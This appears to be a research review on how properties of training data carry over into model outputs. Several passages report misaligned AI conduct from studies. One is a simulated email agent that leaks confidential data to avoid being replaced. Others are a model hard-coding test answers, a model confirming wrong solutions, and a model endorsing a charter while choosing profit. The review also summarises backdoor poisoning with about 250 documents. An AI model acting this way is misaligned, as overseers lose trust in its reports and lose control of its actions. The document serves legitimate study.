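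Generated images lacked a more basic property far more often than they broke the loose rules. Every training picture contained all its parts, such as a sun, a pole and a shadow, but 25% to 42% of the generated images lacked at least one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the checking program found parts by color and would have missed any in the wrong color. The loose rules apply only to complete images. The single violation was among about 5,300 of these, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.09%.

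Large models make comparable mistakes with real scenes. Han and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev drew shadows in the wrong direction and reflections that didn't match the objects in front of the mirror. Photographs obey the laws of optics, but drawings and edited pictures often don't, so at best nearly all the images in such training data obey them. Han and colleagues also cite work that attributes errors such as extra fingers to models blending distinct kinds of training image. The discs that were 35% red look like a simple case of this blending.

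### Legal moves and valid routes

Board games allow a stricter test, because a program can check every move. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so a move's legality depends on the whole board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from legal games. The researchers gave the model the opening part of games it hadn't seen and checked whether its top-ranked next move was legal.

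One version of the Othello model was trained on synthetic games and another on championship games. A program generated the synthetic games from the rules, while the championship games came from real online play, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which reuses both datasets. The model's top move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on synthetic games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% with no training.

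Every game in both training sets obeyed the rules, yet one model broke them about 500 times as often as the other. Good players ignore most of the legal moves open to them, so their games probably show less about which moves are legal. A program can also generate far more games than people have recorded. Memorization can't explain the lower rate, because a model trained on 20 million games that excluded every test sequence had an illegal top move only 0.02% of the time.

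These rates are per move, and an Othello game can last 60 moves. If the rates stayed the same while each model played full games on its own, about 99.4% of the first model's games would be entirely legal, but only about 4% of the second's. Ordinary sampling would probably produce more illegal moves, since it sometimes picks moves the model ranks lower.

Results in chess are similar. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) reports a test of a GPT model trained on transcribed human games. A check of those games found no illegal moves. The model never moved a piece off the board, but it occasionally moved one in a way that piece can't move. Pawns had the lowest error rate. Bishops had a considerably higher rate than rooks, although the two have the same number of possible movements. The bishop's rule may be harder to infer because a bishop's move changes both the letter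 and the number of its square in chess notation, while a rook's changes only one. Models trained on fewer games made more errors.

A model can produce valid output without having learned the rule behind it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through New York. The models gave valid directions, but the street map implied by those directions was wrong, and the errors became apparent when the models had to handle detours. A model that rarely breaks a rule on ordinary prompts can therefore break it much more often on unusual ones.

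### Anachronisms in models trained on old text

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) compares several ways to make a model write like a person of the past. Prompting a modern model didn't produce convincing results, and readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's output from authentic text. The remaining option was GPT-1914, a small model pretrained on books published between 1880 and 1914. The paper calls this approach "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism", but also says that some anachronism may be unavoidable.

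The leaks that Luo and colleagues traced to misdated volumes suggest that the guarantee is no more reliable than the dating of the corpus. Digitizing an old book can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues found that the newest AI systems for reading scanned pages make fewer errors than older software but tend to insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that outputs the phrase "Digitized by Google".

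Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of post-training as well. A program accepted an answer as training data only if every word in it came from a passage written before 1914 or from a short list of function words. One model trained on these answers still stated correctly that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919. The researchers haven't traced where the model got this information.

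After post-training, talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff, up from 8.8%, and 0.9% of events after it, up from 0.3%. Post-training may have brought out modern facts that talkie had already learned, or it may have added some, since it included conversations with a modern model.

*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) corrects for this by testing period models on word senses that arose after their cutoff, then adjusting the score for how well each model did on earlier senses. We can do the same for events by dividing the share a model gets right after its cutoff by the share it gets right before it. The finished talkie scores 1.7% and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM scores 3.0%, although talkie leaks more in absolute terms. The comparison is rough because it rests on about nine leaked events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM.

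The same researchers noticed that stronger models appear to leak more, and pointed out that new word senses don't arise arbitrarily. A capable model might work out a later meaning from earlier ones without reading any later text. If so, removing every misdated document would still leave some anachronisms.

### Fingerprints in every training image

Researchers can also add a property to the training data and then look for it in the outputs. Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, trained one network to hide a 100-bit string invisibly in an image and another to read it back. They put the same string in every training image, trained GANs on these images in the usual way, and used the second network to read the string from the generated images. It recovered 93% to 99% of the bits, depending on the model and the dataset.

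To decide whether an image carries the fingerprint, one counts the matching bits and asks how often chance alone would produce as many. Each bit of an unmarked image has a one-half chance of matching, so the probability of at least *k* matches is

$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.5^{100}$$

For 75 matches, *p* is about 0.0000003. With this threshold, Yu and colleagues correctly sorted every real and generated image in their tests.

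The reader recovered all 100 bits from the training images, but probably not from every output. If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per bit means that only 37% of images carry the complete string, and 93% accuracy means that fewer than one in 1,000 do. The weaker property of matching at least 75 of the 100 bits did carry over to every image tested.

The result depended on how the string was hidden. When the researchers used two older techniques, which alter the numbers that JPEG compression stores, the reader recovered 51% and 53% of the bits, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that GANs pick up patterns made by a neural network more easily than those made by a hand-designed procedure.

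Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on diffusion models in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*. They set their watermark detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images, so a detection rate of 1% means it found nothing. The detector flagged every training image and 82.5% of the outputs from a diffusion model that worked directly on pixels. When they trained a second model on the first model's outputs, the detector flagged 82.2% of the second model's images.

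Most high-quality diffusion models compress each image into a smaller code, called a latent representation, and learn to generate these codes rather than pixels. When Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on marked images, the detector flagged 0.32% of its outputs. The compression step had discarded the fine detail that held the mark, so the mark was in every image file but absent from the codes the model learned from.

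Three other watermarks survived compression, but latent diffusion models still failed to learn them. Detection stayed at chance even after 800 passes over a single marked image. Meintz and colleagues had more success with a watermark they designed for image generators that produce tokens one at a time, as language models do. The detector found it in 90% to 97% of the first model's images, and in 29% to 38% of the images from models trained on those images.

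Later designs have partly overcome this problem. *HMARK* (2025) argues that diffusion models are likely to reproduce a mark that changes an image's visible content, because they learn that kind of structure, and tend to lose a mark placed in a space they don't learn. *BitMark* (2025) reports a watermark that carries over to other image models fine-tuned on marked images. In *SERUM* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two diffusion models on marked images and detected the mark in 77% of one model's outputs and 97% of the other's. When they fine-tuned the first model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, they detected the mark in 52% of its outputs.

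### Watermarks throughout the training text

A common text watermark, often called a green-list watermark, makes some words more likely. Before each token, a program combines the preceding tokens with a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the scores of the green tokens. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

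If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the detector calculates

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If γ is one quarter, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 100 green tokens has a *z* of 8.2, far higher than chance could plausibly produce. Detectors usually report a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. The median p-value for unmarked text is 0.5.

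Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested whether a model would learn the watermark from watermarked text alone. They generated 640,000 passages with a watermarking program, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them, and then had it write 200-token texts without the program. The results depended heavily on how many preceding tokens determined the green list.

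| Preceding tokens that set the green list | Median p-value with the watermarking program | Median p-value after training on marked text |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

All three watermarks were about equally easy to detect in text from the program, but some were harder for the model to learn. With one fixed list, the model only has to favor certain tokens everywhere. If the preceding token determines the list, the model has to learn a separate set of preferences for every token in the vocabulary. If the two preceding tokens determine it, the model has to learn a separate set for every pair, and its typical output in that case would not count as watermarked by any normal standard.

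Models could learn the two-token watermark with more training. Gu and colleagues also trained models to match the watermarked probabilities directly, and five times as much of this training lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. Greedy decoding also made the learned watermarks stronger, probably because a small preference for green tokens then determines every close choice.

An investigator who pools enough text can detect much fainter traces. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls a watermark radioactive if training on marked text leaves such traces, and shows that fine-tuning leaves them even when only 5% of the training text is marked. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a sensitive test in which the investigator feeds the original marked texts to the suspect model, records the model's most likely token at each position, and checks whether these predictions lean toward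 the tokens that the watermark favors. A positive result is good evidence that the model learned from marked text, but it doesn't mean that a reader could detect the mark in any single output.

### Whether later training removes a mark

Gu and colleagues continued training their watermarked models on ordinary web text, and the watermark disappeared. *Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of later training. For Llama 2 7B trained on text with a green-list watermark, the p-value for detecting the watermark in a single output was initially 10⁻¹¹. Continued pretraining on unmarked text raised it to 0.5, leaving no sign of the watermark. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, raised it to 0.03 when all the weights were updated, but only to 7 × 10⁻⁹ with LoRA.

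Pooling many outputs made the mark easier to detect after instruction tuning, with a p-value of 10⁻¹³¹. After continued pretraining of all the weights, even the pooled test did not detect it. As a different kind of mark, Xu and colleagues taught the same model to answer a secret trigger with a particular target word. This response remained easy to detect after every kind of training they tried. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so later training probably has few chances to change the response. A green-list watermark, by contrast, affects the choice of every token, so training on any unmarked text tends to weaken it.

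*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a milder case. After a second round of fine-tuning, on human-written text, a test still detected traces of the watermark, but the result was about half as significant. This is consistent with the other results because the test was for any remaining trace, not for a mark in each output.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, tried to make a green-list watermark more durable. They worked with models made up of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token, and trained the preference for green tokens into a few secretly chosen experts. The detector found the mark in an average of 92.5% of texts across eight models, at a 1% false alarm rate. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it found the mark in 60% to 66%. They also trained ordinary models on the marked models'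 outputs, and the detector found the mark in 79% to 81% of the new models' texts.

A model can even acquire a watermark without seeing any marked text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student model learned from another model's scores, which slightly favored answers with certain features of wording, form or strategy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakened the student's preferences about form without erasing them, and left a preference about strategy essentially unchanged after 1,024 steps. Training designed to remove the mark was much more effective. In one setting, 2,048 steps of fine-tuning against the mark reduced the effect to 7.2 percentage points, and reinforcement learning against it reduced the effect to 1.8.

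### Which rules carry over

The failure rates below aren't strictly comparable, since some count images, some count single moves and one counts answers to questions.

| Property of the training data | How often the outputs lacked it |
|---|---|
| At least 75 of 100 fingerprint bits match (GANs) | No failures found |
| Legal Othello moves, synthetic games | 0.01% of top-ranked moves |
| Loose rules about simple pictures | 1 in about 5,300 complete images |
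| No events after a cutoff date (near-universal) | Up to 0.9% of questions |
| Legal Othello moves, championship games | 5.17% of top-ranked moves |
| Watermark in every image, model works on pixels | 17.5% of images |
| All parts of a simple picture present | 25% to 42% of images |
| Watermark in every image, model works on compressed images | More than 99% of images |

A rule that seems simple to a person isn't necessarily easy for a model. Models did far better at making legal Othello moves than at drawing pictures that contain a sun, a pole and a shadow, even though a child could check the pictures and checking an Othello move requires working out the whole board. The amount of training data may explain much of this, because the Othello researchers could generate millions of games, while the picture models learned from a few thousand images.

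Two of the experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the rule itself. Han and colleagues put a loose rule and an exact rule in the same pictures, and the models learned only the loose one. Gu and colleagues kept the model, the number of passages and the strength of the watermark constant, and the model learned less as the rule came to depend on more of the preceding text. Together, the results suggest that a rule carries over best if it tolerates small errors and requires little context, whereas honesty under pressure depends on a great deal of context.

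## When several properties hold in every example, which one does the model learn?

The experiments so far tested one rule at a time, mostly on inputs that resembled the training data. A real corpus has many properties that hold in every document. If every document is in English, polite and honest, a model that fits the corpus will usually show all three properties on prompts that resemble the corpus. On other prompts, the model can show some of them without the others, and the corpus doesn't determine which.

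### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Suppose the documents are questions with answers, all in English, and a user then asks a question in French. Rule *A* is "answer in the language of the question" and rule *B* is "answer in English". Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two rules after training data *D*:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

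On an English question, both rules predict an English answer, so the data is equally probable under each. The first factor on the right is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. If they were 9 to 1 in favor of *A* before training, they are still 9 to 1 after a million documents. A single French question with a French answer would change them. If *A* gives that answer a probability of 99% and *B* gives it 0.1%, the odds rise to 8,910 to 1.

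Politeness and honesty raise the same problem. On a French prompt, each of the three properties could hold or fail, which makes eight combinations, and the corpus is consistent with all of them. A model that was rude and dishonest in French would fit the corpus as well as one that was polite and honest in every language.

The argument covers only rules that make the training text equally probable. An English corpus never strictly contradicts the rule "every document is polite, and half are in French", but each English document halves that rule's odds relative to "every document is polite and in English", so 20 documents reduce them about a millionfold. More data can therefore teach a model to write in English when it starts a document from nothing, but not what should follow an opening that never occurs in the data.

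Neural networks don't calculate these odds explicitly, but the same limit applies to them. Two sets of weights that give every training text the same probability have the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor either. Which one training produces then depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure, anything the model learned earlier, and chance, which together play the role of the prior.

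D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then stress-tested them on behavior that the usual evaluation doesn't cover. Models with matching scores on ordinary test data diverged on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A good score on held-out data therefore isn't enough to determine which rule a model has learned, and a second training run on the same data may produce a model that has learned a different one.

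### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

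The agent still dodged obstacles on levels it had never seen, but it headed for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in training, and going right is probably easier to learn because it doesn't require recognizing a coin.

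In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Either choice is consistent with the training data, and nobody had specified that the agent should prefer color over shape.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw score can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that when coins were placed at random in *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a simple program that always moved right got it in 55.5%. They then gave a learning system images from 50 new levels, without any rewards, and it produced two candidate goals that both fit the training data. A person picked the right one from a pair of pictures. This one bit of information was enough only because the system had already narrowed the possibilities to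 two. After further training toward the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 65% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals with no human choice.

The other remedy is to include levels where the two goals diverge. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Small shares aren't always enough. In the three maze games tested in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the two goals diverged in about 10% of levels for two of the games and about 1% for the third.

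Real training stops short of the best possible result, which explains the apparent conflict between this and the odds calculation, where one French answer was nearly decisive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of separating levels is no larger than this shortfall (with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1), an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as well trained, because it loses reward only on levels that hardly affect its average.

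They therefore trained agents on the levels with the highest regret, the gap between the best attainable reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret wherever the cheese isn't in its usual corner, so those levels come up increasingly often. In that game, every regret-based method they tried produced agents with the right goal when 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals, while standard training failed at that share. The best version worked in all three games even when one level in 100,000 distinguished them, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best attainable reward, which is rarely available outside such simple games. A version that estimated this reward from experience did worse than standard training in the most complex game.

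### Explaining a trait away

In 2025, two teams independently found a way to change which rule a language model learns without changing the answers it trains on. With this method, called inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, then leave out that instruction when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote every answer to a set of short math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers showed both traits on unrelated questions. The researchers then trained other models on the same answers, but with a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) to speak Spanish. When tested without that prompt, GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction to use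 capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and the capitals disappeared.

After a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with the Spanish instruction, 75% of its answers were in English and in capitals when a neutral prompt asked it to be concise. After training with the capitals instruction, 96% were in Spanish without capitals. No training answer had either combination. The 75% figure fell to 35% under a slightly different neutral prompt, so the effect depends on the prompt's wording even in this simple case.

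This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a trait in every training answer must appear in the outputs, and the odds argument explains it well. If the training prompts don't ask for Spanish, "always answer in Spanish" is the obvious rule for the model to learn. But when every system prompt asks for Spanish, "do what the system prompt asks" fits the answers just as well, and an assistant model has already learned to do that.

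Tan and colleagues similarly propose that if the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training on that answer changes the model's general behavior less, because the answer is less surprising. To test this, they first taught Qwen to answer in German when the prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When this second stage used a generic prompt, the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when it used the prompt "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt had no such effect on a model that had skipped the first stage, so the effect depends on what the model already associates with the instruction. A second version of the experiment, which used capitals instead of German, showed a weaker effect.

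The method also works on less visible traits. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the model almost never gave malicious answers in ordinary use, though it still wrote flawed code. A longer prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

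*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can learn something useful from flawed examples. In one of its four experiments, every training solution to a programming problem cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test, and the inoculation prompts asked for this hard-coding. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as one about the programming language, did much worse.

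Another of their tests is a direct case of underspecification. In the training data, a user proposed a solution to a math problem and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The user was always right, so "agree with the user" and "agree with correct solutions" fit the data equally well, and the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

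Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait in the starting model, before any training. Across their tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This method fails if the starting model doesn't follow the instruction at all, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this is common for harmful traits, perhaps because the model refuses.

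### Where the trait returns

Inoculation usually leaves the trait in the model but makes it conditional. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. A model fine-tuned without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt. When the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%.

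Other prompts also brought the trait back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", models called themselves Hitler from 0% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the trait. In a separate test, models inoculated against the effects of flawed code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt only asked them to be truthful.

The odds argument also applies here. Every training example carried the same instruction, so the data were equally consistent with "do this when asked to", "do this when the prompt mentions roleplaying" and "do this whenever there is a system prompt". The trait doesn't always appear this widely. Dubiński and colleagues found that with a different inoculation prompt, it appeared only under near copies of that prompt. Training a model on its own answers also helped. In a test with false answers to trivia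 questions, the model gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after such training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a special "quarantine" token, an invented word that users are less likely to type by accident than an ordinary instruction. Prompts with related cues still raised the misalignment score, from 0.21 to as much as 0.51, and negating the instruction often failed to switch the behavior off.

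If the boundary is loose because every example included the instruction, a natural fix is to leave it out of some. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in clean examples, which lack the unwanted trait, under other prompts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares this approach with the original and with a method built around a new word. A Qwen model gave these results on a sports task.

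| Training method | Leakage of the unwanted trait (0 to 1) | Wanted trait retained |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Clean examples under other prompts | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| Inoculation with a new word | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Ordinary inoculation suppressed most of the unwanted trait, but also most of the wanted one. On a third model family, OLMo, it left leakage almost unchanged (0.424, against 0.425 without it). The improved methods require developers to sort the examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that bad examples wrongly placed in the clean set increased leakage at every error rate tested, while clean examples that wrongly received the instruction made little difference.

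### Documents that explain the reasons

Inoculation attaches an explanation to each training example. Developers can also supply an explanation before fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on example conversations, they train the model on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

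Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. The researchers wrote a spec for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the conversations.

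A second experiment tested safety. The model acted as a company's email agent, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of replacement can distort judgment, and the fine-tuning data contained only short conversations unlike the email task. With both stages, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

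The advantage may shrink as developers add more demonstrations. For the newer Qwen model, fine-tuning with reasoning alone reduced harmful actions to nearly zero at the largest scale tested, so there was no room to measure a benefit from the documents.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared different ways of writing the spec. When it gave only five bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. The older Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%. Adding more detailed rules instead, to the same total length, cut it to 12%.

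Earlier work had found a much smaller effect. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a model on conversations in which it refused all medical questions, along with statements that chatbots should answer questions about particular body parts. For those body parts, the statements had an effect equivalent to raising the chance of an answer from 1% to 3%. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that these statements contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations, while the documents in the cheese experiment favored one explanation over others that also fit the demonstrations.

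Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with models that chose which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. One model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit always favored the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Another model, trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same demonstrations, chose profit 92% of the time.

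The researchers then replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. But in conversation, the charter model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that midtraining is brittle. From a developer's point of view it is, but the result is also roughly what the odds argument predicts. All 8,192 demonstrations now fit "maximize profit", while 164 contradict "follow the charter". If each of those 164 were 99 times as probable under "maximize profit", ten of them would shift the odds by a factor of about 10²⁰, enough to outweigh any plausible prior. The 2% of random coins that helped the CoinRun agent worked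 in the same way as the 2% of bad demonstrations that misled the charter model.

The training method matters too. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on the ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it often wrote about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

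### What curators can do

A curator who wants honesty to carry over to French can add honest French documents to break the correlation between honesty and language. The general approach is to keep the intended property constant and vary everything that accompanies it, including language, tone, topic and layout, since learned values can depend on the chat format. Nobody can vary everything, so it makes sense to start with cases where plausible rules lead to different outputs. Stress tests can help find these cases. Breaking the correlation in 1% to 10% of examples worked in simple games, but that range is only a rough guide for text. Curators also need to search for examples that favor the wrong rule, because a few can outweigh a large body of documents.

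The alternative is to tell the model which property the examples are meant to teach, either with an instruction that accounts for an unwanted trait or with documents that explain the reasons for a wanted one. This helps when few examples show one property without the others, but it works best for choosing between rules that already fit the demonstrations.

Honesty under pressure is hard for both approaches because a curator can't demonstrate every form of pressure and has to rely on stated principles for the rest. Baines and colleagues tested something similar by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the demonstrations. Midtraining on documents about all seven rules raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The documents included examples of dispatchers following the two rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced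 these examples with general descriptions.

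## Does training only on safe text produce a model that behaves safely?

Developers can't show a model the right response to every situation, so removing bad examples from the training text looks like a simpler way to make it safe. Li and colleagues describe data filtering as the most common safety measure in pretraining. Some developers combine it with later safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering explicit content and personal data out of the corpus, then training the model on safety principles after pretraining.

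Filtering alone could fail for three reasons. The filter may miss some harmful text. The model may combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. And a model that has never seen harmful text may not recognize a request it should refuse.

### Unsafe images from a filtered training set

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested filtering by training the same text-to-image model on sets with different shares of unsafe images. A safety classifier flagged 96,000 of 7.94 million images (1.2%) for content such as violence, nudity or weapons. The researchers trained one model on the full set and another on the set without the flagged images. For two more models, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the set. Each model produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

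| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe outputs about 1% of the time, which is low enough to be classifier error, so filtering made no measurable difference. On adversarial prompts, filtering the original set reduced unsafe outputs from 22.8% to 18.3%. This is consistent with the KL bound, which gives no guarantee for prompts unlike the training data.

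The filtered model's overall rate of unsafe images ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across four classifiers, but under all four it was lower than the rate for the model trained on the full set. After filtering, 16.3% of all outputs from a model three times as large were unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the smaller one.

The training images were filtered, but the model also used a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers, which other developers had already trained on other data. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced this encoder with one trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Some of the unsafe behavior therefore depended on the encoder, whose training data the filter didn't cover. The encoder doesn't explain all of it, though, and deleting the direction that represented unsafe content in the original encoder's output didn't lower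 the rate.

### Harmful documents that slip through

Suppose 5% of a corpus of 500 million text documents, or 25 million, are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful documents leaves 250,000. If it removes nothing else, about one in 1,900 of the remaining documents is harmful. Inspection could miss them, since a person who read 1,000 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, would have a 59% chance of finding none.

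A 99% catch rate may also be optimistic. Li and colleagues compared several safety classifiers and adopted one that recognized 91.3% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3.6% of safe ones. At those rates, a filter would leave about 2.2 million harmful documents in the example corpus and discard 17 million harmless ones. Both rates come from benchmarks of model answers, so accuracy on web pages could be better or worse.

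Adding a second filter with the same 99% catch rate would reduce 250,000 leaked documents to 2,500, but only if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. Both may miss the same unusual wording or obscure topic. *DETER* (2026), which examines ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, notes that one classifier both selected the training data and defined some of the tests, so the tests may miss the same material as the filter. Passages that should be removed also appear in documents about other subjects. A filter that works on individual tokens can remove these passages, but one that works on whole documents keeps them.

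A small number of documents can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiments, the backdoor was to output gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

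The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

By this measure, the example filter lets through 1,000 times as many documents as an attacker would need. To leave only 250, it would have to catch 99.999% of the harmful ones. But the comparison has limits, because an attacker's documents all train the same behavior, while the documents a filter misses cover many different topics. The result shows that a tiny share of a corpus can change a model's behavior, but not that a typical leaked document will.

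Friedrich and colleagues found instead that the share of unsafe images mattered more than the number. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million rather than 7.94 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The odds argument may explain why the two results differ. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so they are equally probable whether the model's rule is "write gibberish after the trigger" or "write normally after the trigger", and adding more of them doesn't dilute the poison. But millions of safe images have captions similar to those of the unsafe images, so adding safe images does make unsafe outputs less likely.

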